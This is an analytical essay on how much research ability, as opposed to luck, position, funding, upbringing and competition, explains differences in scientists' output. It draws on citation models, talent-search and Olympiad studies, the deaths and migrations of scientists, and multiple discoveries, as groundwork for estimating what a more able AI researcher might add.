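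Luck accounts for most of the spread in citations among single papers, but much less of the spread among careers. The random draw contributes 0.93 to the variance (the square of the SD) of the natural logarithm of a paper's citations, and Q contributes 0.21. Q therefore accounts for only 18% of the spread among single papers, and it is nearly impossible to predict which paper will succeed. Luck tends to average out over many papers, so a scientist's average is much easier to predict. In a career of 28 papers, which is typical for this sample, Q accounts for about 86% of the spread in scientists' average log citations.

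*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. In all of them, luck accounted for more than half of the spread in the impact of single works. In the sciences, its share ran from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. For physics, the paper's estimates imply 54%, far below the 82% among the long-career physicists. One likely reason is that the earlier sample left out people with short or interrupted careers. Physicists who survive decades of selection probably differ less from one another, which makes luck's share look larger.

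The labels "luck" and "ability" are more specific than the mathematics supports. The random draw covers everything that varies from one paper to the next, including the topic, the co-authors and the effort. Q covers everything that stays constant across a scientist's papers, which could include ability but also a permanent post at a famous university. Two of the researchers behind the model described Q differently. In *New study*, a Northeastern University news article about the research, senior author Albert-László Barabási called it a combination of ability, education and knowledge. Sinatra told the same outlet that it is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives that person's output. She added that it may reflect institution, location and even gender.

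### Reproducing the personal factor without talent

Simkin (2021) showed in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that differences in Q can appear among scientists of equal talent. He started from scientists' habit of copying references from other papers. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80% of citations. A fake paper that a publisher invented to illustrate its reference style collected 400 citations.

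In Simkin's simulation, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each. The first round of citations is random. In later rounds, scientists copy citations from the round before, and they are more likely to copy one if the cited author already has many citations. The chance is proportional to the logarithm of that author's total, so going from 100 to 1,000 citations raises it more than going from 1,000 to 1,900. Self-citations make up 10% of citations, and the simulation's 20 rounds represent ten years.

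The 25 most-cited papers included three or more by the same scientist in over half of the runs. If citations were independent of the author, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The spread of scientists' average citations also resembled the one that Sinatra and colleagues had attributed to Q. Simkin also found that they had miscalculated one of the curves for the pure-chance model in their comparison. After the correction, the Q model still fitted better, but by much less.

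However, all the papers in Simkin's simulation appear at the same moment, so it can't reproduce the finding that Q stays the same for decades. That stability is the best evidence against strong feedback. If each success brought more citations to everything that followed, papers published after a scientist's most cited paper should do better than those before it, and among the physicists they did not. This doesn't rule out an advantage that exists from the start and never changes, such as training in a leading laboratory.

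Simkin also compared citations with prizes in mathematics. Only six of the 22 Abel Prize winners were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was missing. Simkin took this as a sign that Q is not mathematical talent. Yet fewer than 1% of mathematicians were on the list, so the prizewinners were about 29 times as likely to be on it as mathematicians in general. Citations are therefore related to the achievements that mathematicians value most, though they miss many of them.

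Ruocco and colleagues (2017) denied that the usual indicators track talent. According to Pluchino and colleagues, Ruocco's group argued that the distributions of these indicators might result from chance and noise, which multiply under the pressure to publish. Medo and Cimini (2016), in *Model-based evaluation of scientific impact indicators*, tested indicators on artificial citation data for scientists whose ability they had set in advance. A scientist's average number of citations per paper recovered that ability well, whatever the length of the career. But their model assumes that ability affects citations, so the result shows only that averaging can remove the noise if citations do respond to ability.

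### Hot streaks

A constant Q is also a simplification, because a scientist's best papers tend to come close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, examined 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. Like Sinatra and colleagues, they found that a scientist's best paper can come at any point in the sequence of papers. But the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be if the papers were in random order.

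Liu and colleagues explained the clustering of scientists' best papers with a model in which a scientist performs at a normal level except during a hot streak, when the typical impact of a paper is higher. By their estimates, 90% of scientists have at least one streak, and about two thirds of those have only one. A streak usually lasts about 3.7 years and can begin at any point in a career. Scientists do not publish more papers than usual during a streak. The 90% estimate depends on the model, but the clustering can be seen directly in the data.

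Lasting ability can't explain why the same person does much better work for four years and then returns to normal. One possibility Liu and colleagues considered is that the scientist finds a groundbreaking idea that leads to several papers. If so, some of the difference between scientists would depend on who happened to find such an idea. But people with a higher normal level also reached a higher level during their streaks, so the lasting differences remained.

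### Prizes, grants and staff

To separate the effect of position from that of ability, researchers need cases in which a scientist's status or resources change but ability does not. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), used appointments as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American funder of biomedical research. They took articles that appointees had published before the appointment and compared the citations these received afterwards with those of similar articles by other scientists. The articles' content was already fixed, so any extra citations must have come from the author's new status.

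The appointment increased citations, but the effect was small and brief. It was larger when readers had more reason to be uncertain about an article's quality, and when the winner had relatively low status beforehand. This is evidence against the idea that famous scientists owe most of their citations to their fame. But most winners were already well regarded, so the award may have added little to their reputations. The study was also designed to exclude the effect of the institute's money on the winners' later research.

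Money may accumulate more readily than attention. In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt published a study of a Dutch grant programme for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. They compared applicants whose review scores fell just above the funding threshold with those just below it; the two groups were presumably about equally able. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no sign that the winners earned the extra money through achievements that the first grant made possible. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for other grants less often.

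This is strong evidence of cumulative advantage in funding, because who won the first grant was close to random near the threshold. It does not show how much the extra money increased scientific output. If additional funding adds little to output, the spread in output could still mostly reflect ability, even with large differences in funding.

Staff are more directly linked to output. In 2022, Sam Zhang and colleagues combined employment, publication and survey records for 78,802 academics at 262 American universities. They found that professors at prestigious universities publish more, mainly because those universities have more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The effect was concentrated in fields where professors usually publish with their research groups. Professors at more prestigious universities did not write many more papers without their group members, and individual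 group members did not publish much more either.

The staffing result weakens the second step of the inference, from a spread in output to a spread in research ability, especially when output is measured by the number of papers. A professor with a group of 15 may publish three times as much as one with a group of five while contributing no more per paper. Universities might give larger groups to better researchers, but the extra papers would still come partly from having more people to do the work.

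### How much of the spread could be ability

Using the figures from Sinatra and colleagues, we can roughly divide the spread in the physicists' career citations by source. The variance of the logarithm of total citations is about 0.77. The number of papers contributes 0.33, Q contributes 0.21, and the tendency of physicists with a high Q to publish slightly more papers adds 0.18. Luck with individual papers averages out over a whole career, leaving a contribution of only about 0.05, or 7%. Such luck therefore can't be the main reason why some of these physicists have many more citations than others. The dispute is mainly about how much of the rest comes from ability and how much from position.

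The table shows what one SD of ability would be worth under four assumptions. The last column extends the same ratio to three SDs.

| What counts as ability | SD of the logarithm of career citations due to ability | One SD of ability multiplies citations by | Three SDs multiply them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q and the number of papers | 0.85 | 2.3 | 13 |
| Q and the extra papers that go with it | 0.65 | 1.9 | 7 |
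| Q alone | 0.46 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Half of the variance of Q | 0.32 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The first row is too generous because part of the difference in the number of papers comes from group size, as the staffing study found. Prizes have only a weak effect on citations, which is a reason not to dismiss Q as mere reputation, but no study has measured how much of Q comes from training, institution or choice of subfield. The half in the last row is therefore only an illustration. Values between 1.4 and 1.9 for each SD seem the most defensible. They are far below the 26-fold gain in Shockley's example, though that example requires an advantage in eight skills at once.

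All four rows describe physicists who stayed in research for at least 20 years. The full group of people who began a doctorate would vary more, both in ability and in whether they found a supervisor, a grant and a permanent job.

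## Test scores in youth and later discoveries

Career records cannot separate research ability from a lasting advantage such as a post at a famous university. Childhood tests do this better because they measure ability before the career begins, so later fame cannot have produced the score. But a high score can itself bring opportunities, and the tests mainly measure skill at solving problems with known answers, which is narrower than research ability.

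### The threshold hypothesis

The threshold hypothesis is that ability stops mattering for achievement above some level. In the popular version, which Stewart-Williams describes and rejects in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the benefits level off at an IQ of about 120, a score that roughly one person in 11 reaches. If the hypothesis were true of research, an AI with far more of this ability than any human would gain nothing from the excess.

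In a 2005 letter to *Science*, 79 academic administrators and researchers saw little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) quotes the letter.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, list four requirements: a test hard enough to separate people within the top 1%, a large sample, outcomes that few people achieve, and enough years for careers to develop. On easier tests, the able and the exceptionally able both get nearly full marks, so their scores can't predict which of them will achieve more, and extra ability appears to make no difference.

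The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam for students four or five years older. Almost all had already scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. The table shows what the men in three groups had achieved by age 33. It leaves out the women because the data for the most select group cover only 24 women.

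| Minimum ability for the group | Men | Average SAT maths score | Any doctorate, including law and medicine | Doctorate in maths, computing, engineering or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 840 | 537 | 26% | 5.6% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 403 | 567 | 31% | 13.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 269 | 729 | 50% | 28.0% |

All these men were in the top 1%, but those in the most select group were five times as likely as those in the least select group to earn a doctorate in the fields shown in the last column.

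The groups took the test in different years, which could explain part of the difference. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) therefore compared the top and bottom quarters within each of the first two groups, which had 1,975 members in all. These quarters averaged 620 and 455 in maths. Twenty years later, more of the top quarter had doctorates, patents, high incomes and tenure at a top-50 American university. When Lubinski and Benbow ranked more than 2,300 participants by their combined maths and verbal scores, the top quarter was also more likely to have published in a peer-reviewed scientific journal. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population, about 1% of whom hold a patent.

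Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at age 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. The result suggests that high scorers' advantage doesn't come only from their scores getting them into graduate school.

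These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at an IQ of 120, or anywhere near the bottom of the top 1%. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about creativity in general. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and they disagreed about where it lies. Larger studies have failed to find one.

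However, the results show only that more ability helps, not how much, because someone with one minor patent counts the same as someone with 40. Lubinski and Benbow stress that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%, since IQs there run from about 137 to over 200. But on a bell curve, half of the people in the top 1% are within four IQ points of the cutoff, so evidence about the far end comes from a few hundred people.

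Some of the advantage may also have come from the project, which offered high scorers fast-paced summer courses. But *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports the same pattern within the top 1% in random samples of gifted students, so the pattern is probably not limited to children who entered talent searches.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

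The International Mathematical Olympiad is a much harder test. Each country can enter up to six school students a year, who attempt six new problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, counting their publications and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.3, so few contestants scored near the maximum.

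Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and year and found that each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics (22% of contestants earned one), 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The increases in the logarithms of publications and citations were about 1.8 times as large for a point on the two hardest problems as for a point on the other four.

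The differences are largest for the rarest achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. But only roughly nine Olympiad contestants, or about 0.2%, won a Fields Medal, so this ratio is very uncertain.

Success at the Olympiad might also have helped contestants' careers directly, by impressing universities. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with those who just missed it. The higher award raised later publications by an estimated 1%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is possible.

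### What one SD of measured ability is worth

Suppose the natural logarithm of researchers' output has an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with measured ability. A researcher one SD higher in ability will then, on average, be 0.3 SDs higher in log output, which multiplies expected output by e^0.3, or about 1.35. The log-normal arithmetic gives a factor of 2.7 for a one-SD difference in log output, but a one-SD difference in ability would correspond to that factor only if the correlation were perfect.

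An increase of one SD in ability multiplies expected output by e^(rσ), where r is the correlation between ability and the logarithm of output, and σ is the SD of that logarithm. This assumes that the logarithm of output is linearly related to ability and has the same spread around the line at every level of ability.

| Correlation of ability with the logarithm of output | Value of one SD of ability if σ = 1 | Value of one SD of ability if σ = 1.5 | Value of three SDs of ability if σ = 1 |
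|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 4.5 times | 20 times |

Correlations at the low end of the table are realistic for the general population. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive test scores and creative achievement in science, although most of its studies relied on self-reported achievements.

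The Olympiad results allow the same calculation with real data. Agarwal and Gaule estimated that each point adds 0.0261 to the logarithm of publications. One SD of the score, 11.3 points, therefore adds 0.295, which multiplies publications by 1.34. The factor for citations is 1.63.

However, the factor for publications combines two effects: high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, and those who did published more. Most contestants never published any mathematics, and one SD of the score raised the chance of a doctorate by 11 percentage points. If contestants without a doctorate published nothing, and the additional mathematicians published as much as the average one, the additional mathematicians account for about 0.22 of the 0.295 increase in the logarithm of publications. The remaining 0.07 comes from the 22% of contestants who had doctorates, so among them one SD of the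 score adds about 0.32 to the logarithm, which is a factor of about 1.4. The same calculation for citations gives a factor of about 1.7.

These figures are more relevant to the value of a better researcher because they leave out the decision to do research. They are also similar to the 1.4 to 1.9 per SD that seemed most defensible for the physicists, even though they come from a different field and use ability measured before the career began.

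(Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms. The factor of 1.34 therefore applies to publications plus one, and for a typical contestant, with about half a publication, it means that publications themselves double. For mathematicians with many papers, adding one makes little difference.)

### Measurement error and range restriction

A test score reflects luck as well as ability. A contestant may be ill, or may have practised a similar problem the week before. Some of the highest scorers were lucky, and their later output makes the return to ability look smaller than it is. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation between scores and later output by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. With a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.34, and the value of one SD of ability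 rises from 1.35 to 1.40.

Luck in research output needs no such correction here, because it lowers the correlation and raises the SD of the logarithm of output by the same factor, so their product does not change.

The difference between what the test measures and research ability as a whole could matter much more. Research ability also includes persistence and research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments well. Suppose that test scores correlate at only 0.5 with research ability and predict output only through it. The correlation of 0.3 between score and output then implies a correlation of 0.6 between research ability and output, and one SD more research ability corresponds to 1.8 times as much output. Nobody has measured the 0.5, but this illustration shows why test scores may understate the returns to research ability as a whole.

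Another common reply to weak correlations is that scientists are a selected group who vary too little in ability for its effect to show, a problem called range restriction. In the top 1% of a bell curve, the SD of ability is less than a third of the SD in the whole population. If ability and the logarithm of output correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they correlate at only about 0.18 within the top 1%, even though each extra IQ point predicts the same percentage increase in output in both groups.

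The reply is correct, but it does not mean that every estimate from a select group is too low. The factor of 1.4 is the gain per SD among Olympiad contestants. If their SD of ability were a third of the general population's, the same slope would give a gain of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, per SD of the general population. Anyone who forecasts that an AI will be "three SDs better" than human researchers must therefore specify which group's SD they are using. In this example, three SDs would give a factor of about 2.7 using the contestants' SD and about 20 using the general population's.

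Among mathematicians with university posts, selection also makes test scores seem to matter less than they do, whatever units are used. Universities hire people for persistence and good ideas as well as for the ability that tests measure, so a mathematician who got a post despite modest scores probably has other strengths. This bias could also affect the factor of 1.4 for contestants with doctorates. Studies that follow everyone from childhood, including those who leave research, avoid it but don't separate the value of ability in research from its effect on who becomes a researcher.

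Data from Finland cover a much less select group, because the country conscripts most young men and tests them when they enter the army. Agarwal and Gaule describe a 2017 study in which Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a significant but relatively weak correlation between conscripts' scores for visual and spatial reasoning and their chances of becoming inventors. Range restriction can't explain much of this weakness, but correlations with rare outcomes are nearly always small. If 1% of men become inventors and each standard deviation of ability doubles a man's chance, the correlation is still only about 0.07.

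The American data are consistent with an effect of that size. Lubinski and Benbow report that 19% of participants with maths scores in the top 1 in 10,000 had a patent by their mid-thirties, compared with about 1% of American adults. On a bell curve, the average member of that group is about four SDs above the population average, so the 19-fold difference would result if each SD multiplied the chance of having a patent by 2.1. That factor probably overstates the effect of ability, because nearly all of these participants were men, who patent more than women, and many came from families that could help them into technical careers.

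### Family income, country and exposure to inventors

In the largest study of inventors' backgrounds, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records for 1.2 million inventors to tax records. About 8.3 of every 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families held a patent by age 30, compared with 0.85 per 1,000 from families with below-median incomes.

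Maths scores in third grade, when American children are eight or nine, strongly predicted who would become an inventor. But they explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from rich and poor families, according to *Nature Versus Nurture*, an NBER summary of the research. Among children with equally high scores, those from low-income families were much less likely to become inventors. Scores from later grades explained more of the gap, which suggests that differences in upbringing increasingly affected the scores. Bell and colleagues estimated that differences in ability at birth explain only 5.7% of the gap.

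They attributed much of the rest to exposure. Children who grow up around inventors, whether parents, parents' colleagues or neighbours, are more likely to become inventors, and they tend to invent in the same narrow class of technology as those inventors. General ability would hardly explain why they patent in that particular field. Lack of money seems to matter less, at least by the time students reach university. At colleges that produce many inventors, students from poor and rich families became inventors at similar rates.

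The Olympiad data show a comparable gap between countries. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published less mathematics than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations, but they treated differences in logarithms as percentages. Exact conversion gives 29% and 43%. For publications, coming from a low-income country made as much difference as scoring about 12 points lower, more than one standard deviation.

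Weaker universities and the appeal of better-paid work could both explain this. Or contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the contest, in which case their ability was lower than their scores suggest.

If a favourable upbringing raises both test scores and later output, part of the apparent return to ability is a return to upbringing. But barriers that keep able people out of research would not hold back an AI in the same way, since a company that builds an AI to do research can put it to work directly. An estimate that includes people who never got the chance to do research may therefore be too low for an AI.

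### What the tests miss

Even exceptional scores do not determine most of a person's career. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning for about four decades. Only 4.1% had earned tenure at a major research university, although that is far above the rate in the general population.

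Interests and commitment explain some of the difference between people with similar scores. The precocious youth study also followed a group of graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments, who had already chosen technical careers. By their mid-thirties, 27% had a patent, compared with 19% of the participants whose maths scores were in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and Benbow also emphasize the hours people are willing to work.

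Tests can also miss relevant abilities. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of gifted children and turned away two future Nobel laureates in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, because they scored below the cutoff on a largely verbal test. Later talent searches added mathematics but not spatial ability, so they miss about half of the children in the top 1% on spatial tests. The developmental psychologist Dona Matthews told Nature (2016) that focusing on predicting who will rise to the top risks undervaluing the children whom the tests miss, and that labelling children "gifted" or "ungifted" can undermine their motivation.

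### Beyond the highest human scores

The data show no threshold within the range of human ability studied, but they cannot establish what happens above that range. Suppose one curve multiplies output by 1.35 with each SD of ability, while another adds 30% of the average researcher's output with each SD. Within one SD of the average, the two curves differ by no more than 5% of the average researcher's output, so they would be hard to tell apart in a study. At ten SDs above the average, the first predicts 20 times the average researcher's output and the second predicts four times. A third curve could fit the human data equally well and then level off.

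Several of the outcomes in these studies are also limited in number, so researchers compete for them. The 50 leading universities have a limited number of tenured posts, and at most four people win a Fields Medal every four years. If every mathematician became more able, the number of posts and medals would stay the same. High scorers' success therefore shows that they outperform their rivals, but not how much faster mathematics would advance if everyone were better. Publications and citations are less limited, though researchers still compete for space in journals and for readers' attention.

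High scores also tend to accompany other useful traits in humans. A teenager who does well at the Olympiad has usually spent years practising difficult mathematics, and the interest and persistence this requires may later help with research. An AI could learn to solve contest problems without learning to choose worthwhile questions. The slope for humans may therefore not apply even to an AI whose score falls within the human range.

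Ability also makes an unusually large difference in mathematics, because mathematicians need little equipment and seldom have to wait for experiments. In a field where experiments take months, one SD of ability may matter less than the Olympiad results suggest, unless it helps researchers choose experiments that make others unnecessary.

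## What happens when leading scientists die or leave, and when others reach the same result

The fourth step of the inference concerns a researcher's counterfactual contribution, or what science would have lacked without them. Nobody can observe this directly. But deaths, dismissals and migrations sometimes remove or add scientists for reasons unrelated to the state of their field, and economists have measured what happened next. Sociologists and historians have collected cases in which several people independently made the same discovery.

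### Co-authors after a sudden death

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. These "superstars" were in roughly the top 5% of their profession, measured by funding, citations, patents and honours. On average, they died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

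Azoulay and colleagues followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. They matched nearly all of them to co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died, choosing people with a similar career age and a similar publication record before the death. They compared the two groups' papers, weighting each paper by how often researchers cite its journal.

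Relative to the matched group, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% and did not recover. Their output of papers written without the star also fell, by about 5%, so the loss went beyond joint projects. This is surprising because most of these ties were weak. At least half of the co-authors had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old. The decline became clear only three or four years after the death, perhaps because co-authors were still working on the star's last ideas or were funded by existing grants.

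An average star had 47 co-authors, and a loss of 8.2% for each adds up to the output of nearly four of them. This total is somewhat too high because papers that several of them wrote together count more than once. A leading scientist's own list of papers can therefore understate their contribution, since some of it appears under other people's names.

The co-authors could have lost either a source of ideas or a patron. Their output fell no more if the star had connections to government funding panels, or if they had worked at the same institution as the star. It fell by about 17% among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest. It also fell by 11% after the deaths of the most-cited stars, compared with 3% after the deaths of other stars, although chance could explain that difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors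 had mainly lost ideas, but said they could not rule out other kinds of patronage, such as influence with journal editors.

### Newcomers to the field

A loss for co-authors need not be a loss for science, because other people may take up the same problems. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), therefore looked at whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a text-matching algorithm to collect other papers on the same topic, and treated the collection as a small subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive, and left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

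After a star died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, but this increase is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and an unusually large share of these papers became highly cited. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star.

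Few of the 452 stars could have directly kept newcomers out of their fields while alive. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on government funding panels and another three edited journals. Newcomers who arrived after a star's death mainly entered the fields of the most accomplished stars, which suggested to Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators held influential positions.

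These results suggest that a star's output late in life can exceed what the field would have lacked without the star, because the star's eminence keeps other good researchers away. But the newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved from other topics, which presumably lost something. They also entered in the largest numbers where the star's work had been losing momentum. The results compare successors with a scientist near the end of a career, so they do not show that anyone could have replaced the same scientist at 35, when the subfield may not have existed. In the earlier study, Azoulay and colleagues noted that they could think of no experiment that would reveal what a field had gained from a star during the star's lifetime.

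### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to estimate how much losing these scientists affected their students, colleagues and departments.

Doctoral students lost a great deal when leading professors left. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) found that raising the quality of a mathematics department's professors by one standard deviation (of faculty quality, not individual ability) increased a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. The student's chance of becoming a full professor rose 10 points, and the chance of ever being cited rose 16 points.

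In a 2012 study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, Waldinger found no sign that the departure of even very good scientists reduced the output of others in the same department. This is compatible with the American results, where working at the same institution as the star also made no difference. Leading scientists seem to help the people they train and those who work on the same problems, wherever they are, more than they help colleagues who only share their workplace.

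*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction was long-term. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department eventually recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging.

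This is some of the best evidence that good researchers can be harder to replace than equipment. However, it comes from a period when physicists needed far less equipment than a particle accelerator, and it measures the value of scientists to a department, not to the world. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. A department that had lost its famous scientists may have struggled to attract able successors, which would prolong its decline without an equal loss to science as a whole.

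### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union added able researchers to American mathematics. For decades, Soviet mathematicians had published almost entirely in Soviet journals and had little contact with the West, so they specialized in different fields. In the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 336 who settled there. They averaged 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, four times the American average.

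Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier mix of fields resembled the Soviet mix. The quarter with the greatest similarity published about 4,000 papers a year from 1992 to 1999, a fifth fewer than their previous records predicted. They also became less likely to write very highly cited papers, and more likely to move to a less productive university or stop publishing. If the main effect of the Soviet newcomers had been to spread new ideas, these Americans should have benefited most.

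The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for this loss. Together, the émigrés and the Americans published about 9,250 papers a year, compared with the 9,480 expected from the Americans' earlier records. Over the longer period up to 2008, papers and citations were both calculated to be about 4% above the prediction. Either difference could be due to chance.

The study is stronger evidence about competition for fixed resources than about the returns to research ability. Taken literally, its result means that several hundred exceptionally productive mathematicians added almost nothing to American mathematics, but the number of academic jobs hardly changed. The departments that award doctorates in mathematics had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in the academic year 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so an émigré who got a post often took the place of an American. Readers' attention was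 limited too. An AI would not need a professorship, but its papers would still compete for readers.

The émigrés' students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than students with American advisers, though the best students may have sought out the émigrés. The difference resembles Waldinger's result for doctoral students in Germany.

### Independent discoveries of the same thing

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, known as multiples. People usually conclude from them that individuals matter less than their fame suggests. According to *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine*, an essay published by Edge, if one scientist had not made a discovery, another would often have made it within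 a few months or years.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who named the Matthew effect, collected 264 multiples, which are discoveries that several people made independently. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton argued in 1961 that multiples are the rule and that discoveries by only one person are the cases that need explaining. He thought many of these single discoveries were "forestalled multiples", because other scientists had been approaching the same result and gave up once they saw it in print. He cited scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence, reasoning that they would not hurry unless rivals were close behind. The argument is hard to test, because Merton could count a discovery as support whether or not anyone duplicated it.

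Merton still allowed for scientific geniuses, whom he defined as people who make many discoveries that a large number of lesser scientists would otherwise have made separately. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. If Merton was right, a genius does the work of dozens of people, even though no single discovery depends on the genius. Returns to research ability could then be high even if other scientists would have made each discovery.

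Chance is a simpler explanation for multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. Some apples end up with several hands on them and others with none. The table compares the numbers expected under this model with those in Merton's collection.

| People who reach for the same apple, or make the same discovery | Expected number of apples | Multiples in Merton's collection |
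|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed chance models of this kind. In 1979 he reported that the same type of curve, a Poisson distribution, fitted a larger collection of 579 multiples, with an average of slightly less than one discoverer per potential discovery. In the apple example, 37% of the apples remain on the tree, and 58% of the rest have only one person reaching for them. Multiples can therefore be common even if no discovery is inevitable, and a discovery made by only one person need not be one that others were pursuing and gave up.

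The model also gives a rough estimate of how much longer science would have waited for a result without its first discoverer. Suppose that independent discoverers appear at a constant average rate, and that news of the first discovery stops further duplication after two years. The extra wait is then about two years if an average of one discoverer appears per two-year window, and about 20 years if the average is 0.1.

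The windows and rates here are illustrative, but the calculation shows why lists of multiples are a biased sample. A discovery with an average of one discoverer is made by two or more people about a quarter of the time. With an average of 0.1 discoverers, this happens about once in 200 times. Lists of multiples therefore consist almost entirely of results that many people were in a position to find, and they don't show how many other results would have taken decades longer.

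### Idea twins and scooped proteins

According to the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, critics complained that Ogburn and Thomas's list did not define precisely what makes two discoveries the same. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, thinks this criticism may have discouraged later research. He developed an automated method that looks for pairs of papers that other researchers often cite together. Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?* explains that the two papers must repeatedly appear in the same parenthetical citation, which suggests that the citing authors credit both with the same idea. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in the PubMed database of biomedical research. The paired papers had very similar texts, and journals had often printed them back to back.

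These pairs are far better evidence that many duplicates are real than a list drawn from history books. But as Clancy notes, it is hard to infer from the pairs how common duplication is. Only papers with plenty of citations can qualify, and the method misses any project that a scientist abandoned after someone else published.

Surveys capture some of those abandoned projects. In one that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two thirds of scientists said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. This is weaker support for Merton than it may seem, because scientists have many chances to be beaten over a career. If each paper independently has a 4% chance of being beaten, a scientist with 28 papers has a 68% chance of being beaten at least once.

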